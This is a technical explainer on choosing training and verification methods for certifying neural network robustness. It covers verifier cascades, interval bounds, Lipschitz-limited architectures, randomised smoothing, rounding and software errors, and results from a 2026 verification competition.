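For anyone who needs robustness certificates, the first question is whether they can retrain the network. If they can't, they need a verifier that suits the existing weights. If they can, training the network to suit a verifier they have enough compute to run is usually easier. After that, the choice depends on the kind of guarantee they need, the computing time available for each certificate, and whether they can change the architecture.

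| Situation | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are fixed | None | An attack, then several verifiers, fastest first |
| Small radius, minutes per certificate | Attack loss with a small IBP share | Branch and bound |
| Large radius | Attack loss with a large IBP share, or plain IBP | IBP, then branch and bound on the rest |
| Certificate needed almost instantly | IBP | IBP |
| Same, and the architecture is free | A network with a built-in Lipschitz limit | Compare the margin with the limit |
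| Statistical guarantee is enough | Training on noisy inputs | Randomised smoothing |

On CIFAR-10, a "small" radius is about 2/255 and a "large" one is about 8/255. The boundary between them varies by dataset because it depends on how many unstable ReLUs and how much cancellation the radius allows.

### When the weights are fixed

When somebody else trained the network, a single verifier's relaxation may not suit the network's weights. Running several verifiers in turn avoids relying on one relaxation. If all the verifiers are sound, an input counts as certified as soon as any of them proves it robust, so the number of certified inputs is at least as high as with the best single verifier.

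Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call this arrangement a cascade. It starts with the fastest verifier and passes on only the inputs that remain unproved. Suppose the first verifier takes time T₁ per input and certifies a share p, and the second takes T₂. The average time is

T₁ + (1 − p)T₂,

which is less than T₂ only if T₁ is less than pT₂. In the 2018 tests by Raghunathan and colleagues, an LP took about five minutes and an SDP about 25. On the LP-trained network, where the LP certified 78% of images, a cascade would average 5 + 0.22 × 25 = 10.5 minutes. On the gradient-trained network, where it certified 3%, the average would be about 29 minutes, longer than running the SDP alone. A trial on a small sample shows whether a fast first stage is worth having.

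Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues tested an LP followed by an SDP on digit classifiers of the same two designs, at a radius of 0.1.

| | Gradient-trained | LP-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by the LP | 42% | 82% |
| Certified by the SDP | 88% | 88% |
| Certified by the cascade | 88% | 88% |
| SDP time per image | 329 minutes | 329 minutes |
| Cascade time per image | 191 minutes | 59 minutes |
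| PGD attack succeeded | 10% | 12% |

Starting the SDP with fewer constraints and leaving out those that barely changed the bound reduced the cascade's times to 111 and 35 minutes.

The certified shares are rough estimates. The paper does not state the number of images, but every share is a multiple of 2%, which would fit a sample of 50. At that size, a result of 88% is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. One sentence in the paper gives the LP result on the LP-trained network as 88%, but the table gives 82%. The table is probably right, because the remaining 18% matches the runtime (18% of 329 minutes is 59 minutes).

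That match also suggests that Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues calculated the cascade times instead of measuring them. Each one equals the SDP's average time multiplied by the share that the LP left uncertified, with no time added for running the LP. The SDP's times for the two networks also agree to a hundredth of a minute at all four radii tested. Separate measurements would hardly match so closely, so the savings are estimates.

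At a radius of 0.1, the cascade saved time but certified no more images than the SDP. At 0.25 on the gradient-trained network, it also certified more. The LP certified 14%, the SDP 22% and the cascade 36%, so the LP and SDP certified no images in common. The SDP is usually the tighter relaxation, but its solver often failed to converge, and the LP certified some of the images the SDP missed. The version with gradually added constraints was slower than the SDP alone at this radius, taking 177 minutes compared with 156.

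A practical cascade should begin with an attack, because once an attack finds an adversarial example for an input, no sound verifier can certify that input. The 2026 competition included such a baseline, SuperSimple, which runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues report that on the main track's 3,373 queries, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations and proved 544 properties, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 violations and proved 1,982 properties. So a simple attack found most of the violations, but most of the proofs needed something stronger than α-CROWN. CROWN and α-CROWN would probably do better on an ordinary test set, because several of the benchmarks exclude images that CROWN could certify easily.

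The choice of method for the last stage depends on the network's size and the shape of the perturbation. A full SDP is worth trying on a network with a few hundred neurons, especially after adversarial training. Branch and bound is the usual choice for larger networks with box-shaped perturbations, and SDP-CROWN suits ball-shaped ones.

### When retraining is possible

When the radius is small and there is time for slow verification, the best choice is to train with a mixed loss that puts a small weight on the IBP term, then verify with branch and bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this pair certifies about 64% of test images, while IBP training with IBP as the verifier certifies about 53%.

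At 8/255 the extra computation achieves much less. For the MTL-IBP network described in the previous section, branch and bound certified only 80 more of the 10,000 test images than IBP did. A system that has to certify each input as it arrives has time to run IBP but not branch and bound.

Kaulen and colleagues argue that certified training should aim for networks that can be verified with little computation, instead of a few more certificates from ever longer time limits. They also worry that only groups with large computing clusters can now compare methods fairly. In the test of six certifiably trained networks described at the start, 2,994 queries each ran for 1,000 seconds without producing an answer, using about 832 hours of computing time in total.

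If nobody needs a proof, adversarial training is still the better option, because it costs less accuracy.

### Networks with a Lipschitz limit

A designer who can choose the architecture can make certification take almost no extra computation, because one ordinary run of the network can give both the prediction and the certificate. This works if the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, meaning that when the input moves by some distance, the vector of class scores moves by no more than that distance. If the input moves by at most ρ, the gap between two scores then changes by at most √2 × ρ, which happens when both scores move by ρ/√2 in opposite directions. The network is therefore robust throughout a ball of radius ρ if its margin at the centre, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, exceeds √2 × ρ.

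To build in the limit, the designer prevents every layer from stretching any vector. ReLU networks do not suit this well. Take the function |x|, which never changes faster than x does. A ReLU network can compute it as

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and the final sum can stretch them by another √2. Multiplying these two factors gives a bound of 2, twice the true value.

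Sorting the pair avoids this problem. If the first layer computes (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting puts the larger number first and gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). Subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by √2 then gives |x|. No step stretches distances, so the product of the limits is exactly 1. The network computes the same function as before, but its architecture now suits the verifier.

A similar idea works for boxes. If no input value changes by more than ε, no entry of the sorted list changes by more than ε, and neither does a weighted sum of the entries if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. SortNet uses layers of this kind, so each score changes by at most ε, and a margin above 2ε is enough to certify the prediction. SortNet beats the best ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but falls behind them at 2/255.

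One likely reason is that the limit applies everywhere, including far from any real image. The gradient bound described earlier has the same drawback. At a large radius, the network's scores need to change slowly anyway, but at a small radius the limit can rule out functions that are robust on the inputs that matter.

### Recurrences that suit intervals

For networks that read long sequences, how the network updates its internal state can matter more than the choice of verifier. The usual verifiers process a sequence of fixed length, and their running time grows with that length. As described earlier, IBP loses no precision from step to step when each number in the state has its own non-negative multiplier, as in Mamba.

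The interval also stays bounded if the multipliers stay below 1. Suppose a state value is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and then added to an input with interval radius 0.1. Each step changes a radius of r to 0.9r + 0.1. Starting from zero, the radius approaches 1 and never exceeds it, so a single calculation covers sequences of every length.

Xie and Alanwar extend this argument to networks with several layers, whose multipliers depend on the input. One of their certificates covers a document preceded by any number of copies of a passage, even if an attacker alters each copy differently. They also train with this certificate. An ordinary robust loss computed on short texts cannot detect state values that take longer to fade than those texts last, so a network can look robust in training but fail on a longer context.

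The results depended on the architecture. On one task, small models based on minGRU, a simplified recurrent network, kept more than 80% ordinary accuracy with every random seed, and their certificates for any number of copies stayed within a few points of those for the document alone. Mamba's accuracy fell below 78% on two of three seeds. Interval bounds can fail completely on the LSTM, an older design. Xie and Alanwar constructed an LSTM with two hidden units whose state differences shrink over time, but its IBP box approaches a width of at least 0.94, however small the perturbation.

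### Controllers and surrogate models

In control engineering, the training loss can also serve as the final check. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller for a simulated quadrotor, a four-rotor aircraft whose state they describe with ten numbers. They wanted to prove contraction, meaning that any two flight paths approach each other exponentially fast in a distance measure that a second network learns.

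Contraction holds if a certain 10-by-10 matrix has a suitable sign at every state in the region considered. CROWN bounds each entry of the matrix over that region. Checking every combination of the entries' upper and lower bounds would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, but an older theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The training loss measures the worst violation of the condition, so the proof for the region is complete once the loss is no longer positive. Training took less than ten minutes, excluding compilation.

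They also rewrote the condition to suit the verifier. With only one state variable, the quantity to check is

2θ²J + 2θv + 2cθ², or equivalently 2θ(v + θ(J + c)).

Suppose θ lies between 0.5 and 1, v between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with c = 0.5. The condition is that the quantity must not be positive. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5 for the first form and −5 to 0 for the second, so only the second form proves the condition. Its range is narrower because θ appears fewer times, and interval arithmetic lets each appearance vary independently.

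The proof covers flight paths that stay inside the region, and it applies to the model's equations, which a real aircraft follows only approximately.

Tsay's surrogate models imitate a complicated function so that an exact solver can optimise it. They follow the same principle, but the final step is different. The solver represents each unstable ReLU with a binary variable and uses the neuron's lower and upper bounds as constants in its equations, so loose bounds on any hidden neuron can slow it down. Tsay therefore penalises the width of every hidden interval, whereas certified training of a classifier usually penalises only the bound on the output.

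### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can handle networks that are too large for any of these bounds, if a statistical guarantee is acceptable, because it only needs to run the network, not examine its weights. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel in many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. Let p be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy of the input to class y. Moving the input by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, this lowers the probability to

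Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), so the majority answer is still y everywhere within that radius.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the user estimates it from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies give class y, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 3.81σ. Unlike a sound verifier, this method has a 0.1% chance of error, because the sample could be misleadingly favourable.

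Smoothing also needs matching training, because an ordinary network often misclassifies very noisy images, which makes p low and the radius small or zero. The usual remedy is to train on images with the same noise level that the certificate will use. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so the deployed system has to run the network many times for each answer.

Smoothing certifies a ball, which is awkward for the boxes used in most of the field because the ball has to contain the whole box. On CIFAR-10, the smallest ball that contains the box for 2/255 has a radius of 2/255 × √3072, or about 0.43. With σ = 0.25, certifying that radius requires p to be at least 0.96, which is demanding but possible. For 8/255, the radius is 1.74. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, σ would have to be at least 0.46 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that much noise hides most of a small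 picture.

Two of the competition tools, NNV and n2v, offer a different statistical method based on conformal prediction, which tests a random sample of inputs and estimates where the output will fall for another input drawn in the same way. The output for a rare adversarial example can fall outside that estimate. Smoothing is stronger in this respect because its guarantee covers every input in the ball, and the only randomness comes from estimating p.

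### Time limits and unfair comparisons

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier, the time limit and the hardware as well as the network. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of 60 queries on certifiably trained image classifiers, with an average limit of six minutes per query. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the images robust, Vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16, PyRAT 6 and SuperSimple none. The benchmark contains many hard queries by design, so the differences would be smaller on a complete test set. But all the tools analysed the same networks, and a user who had run only one tool could easily have blamed the networks for that tool's failures.

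The same problem affects comparisons between training methods. In the cascade tests, the LP-trained network looked about twice as robust as the gradient-trained one when verified with the LP, but the SDP certified the same share of inputs for both. The LP-trained network had an advantage only because it was trained for the LP.

Branch and bound gives a fairer comparison, but it still favours networks with few unstable ReLUs because they need fewer splits. A comparison should therefore use the strongest verifier that is practical to run on every network, with the same compute limit, and also report accuracy under attack. If one network's certified accuracy is higher than another's accuracy under attack, the first network is more robust on those inputs. If the two networks' ranges from certified accuracy to accuracy under attack overlap, the comparison is inconclusive.

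### Rounding errors

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In exact arithmetic, a network that adds 100,000,000 to a number x and then subtracts 100,000,000 outputs x. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the computer returns 0 for every x between −4 and 4. If the output is the margin and x lies between 1 and 2, a proof in exact arithmetic shows a margin of at least 1, while the deployed network produces a tie. Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but much smaller errors can change the sign of a margin very close to zero. A dishonest developer could also exploit rounding to obtain certificates for a network that is not robust.

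A verifier can account for rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Xie and Alanwar rechecked most of their certificates this way, but they state that the certificates apply to the network in exact arithmetic, not to a deployed 32-bit version. To cover the deployed version, the verifier must also allow for the network's rounding errors.

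Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the limits very slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to obey the limits exactly, and the organisers ran it through a fixed version of standard software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample received full points, but the counterexample did not count against a tool that had reported a proof.

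### Software errors

A programming mistake can produce a false proof, and such a mistake is hard to notice when no attack succeeds. In the 2023 competition, the tool Marabou reported a proof for every query on a set of vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models. No participant found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

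In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) created networks with known adversarial examples. They chose random inputs and picked a second point inside the box around some of them. They trained each network to misclassify these planted points, and used adversarial training to remove other adversarial examples that PGD could find. They aimed for the networks to misclassify the planted points by only a small margin, because attacks find badly misclassified points more easily. Any verifier that certifies a box containing a planted point has a bug. The collection has 26 networks and 206 planted points, and it revealed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

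The test works only if the verifier's attack misses the planted point, because a verifier that finds the point never runs the code that constructs proofs. Of the 60 queries in the 2026 version, α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45, proved 14 and received a penalty for the last one. The benchmark therefore tested α,β-CROWN's proofs on very few of the planted points. NeuralSAT found only 13 valid counterexamples and received eight penalties.

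The vision transformers were also in the 2026 competition, where a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the competition had almost no way to check them, because the benchmark's creators had removed images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example. Elsewhere in the main track, ACT had ten results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Its score on the transformers is weak evidence until somebody checks the proofs independently.

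A tool can give many correct answers without proving them. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it has found stay within the permitted range. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers counted 204 of them as correct and penalised only two of the tool's results. A new tool can also be reliable. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second and had no penalised results.

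A cascade is especially vulnerable to such errors, because a false proof from any one of its verifiers counts as a certificate. When mistakes would be serious, a user can require two independently written tools to agree, which certifies fewer inputs but makes each certificate more trustworthy. It would be better if every verifier output a proof that a small separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal for the competition.

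### How large the certified networks are

The largest image classifier in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested on it. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as these results for the same tool show.

| Network | Parameters | Input values | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
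| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Some of the VGG-16 queries allowed changes to only one pixel, which can leave most ReLUs stable even in a very large network. The vision transformers are tiny, but their attention layers multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input, and the results are hard to bound. For the residual network, α,β-CROWN also found counterexamples to 38 properties, so it left only 23 unsettled.

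Verification work on language models still covers only individual parts of the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to certify statements about attention in the first two layers, meaning which earlier words a layer draws on. The main tests use only five sample texts, and the certificates do not cover the model's final output. CROWN gave better bounds than IBP on smaller models, but IBP did better on GPT-2, so results from small networks may not show which verifier to use on a large one.

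Current open-weight language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion. That is thousands of times as many as VGG-16 has. Nobody has published a sound robustness certificate for the complete output of such a model.

A more realistic option is to certify a small network that works alongside a large one. In one competition benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and small classifiers with 128 hidden neurons sort these lists into two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries on these classifiers, proving 418 properties and refuting 662. The proofs cover boxes that each contain the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. Another rewording might fall outside the box, so the proofs do not guarantee that the complete system handles every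 rewording correctly.

### What a certified claim must state

The competition report contains a good example, a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.04%, about one percentage point higher than that of the distilled network described in the previous section. The table compares the published details with those a reader needs.

| A claim must state | Published details |
|---|---|
| The network and its training | Seven-layer convolutional network, trained with MTL-IBP |
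| The changes allowed | Up to 2/255 for each input value |
| The inputs tested | All 10,000 test images |
| The verifier, time limit and hardware | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 seconds per image; hardware not stated |
| The result for every input | 8,354 classified correctly, 6,604 of them certified; 658 timed out |
| Accuracy under a named attack | Not stated |
| The arithmetic that the proof covers | Not stated |
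| The images used for tuning | Not stated |

The missing attack accuracy matters least here, because the number of time-outs gives an upper limit on true robust accuracy if every result is correct. The missing information about tuning is more serious, because researchers in this field often tune on the test images. Since the hardware isn't reported, readers can't tell how many of the 658 unsettled images a faster machine would have settled within the same time limit.
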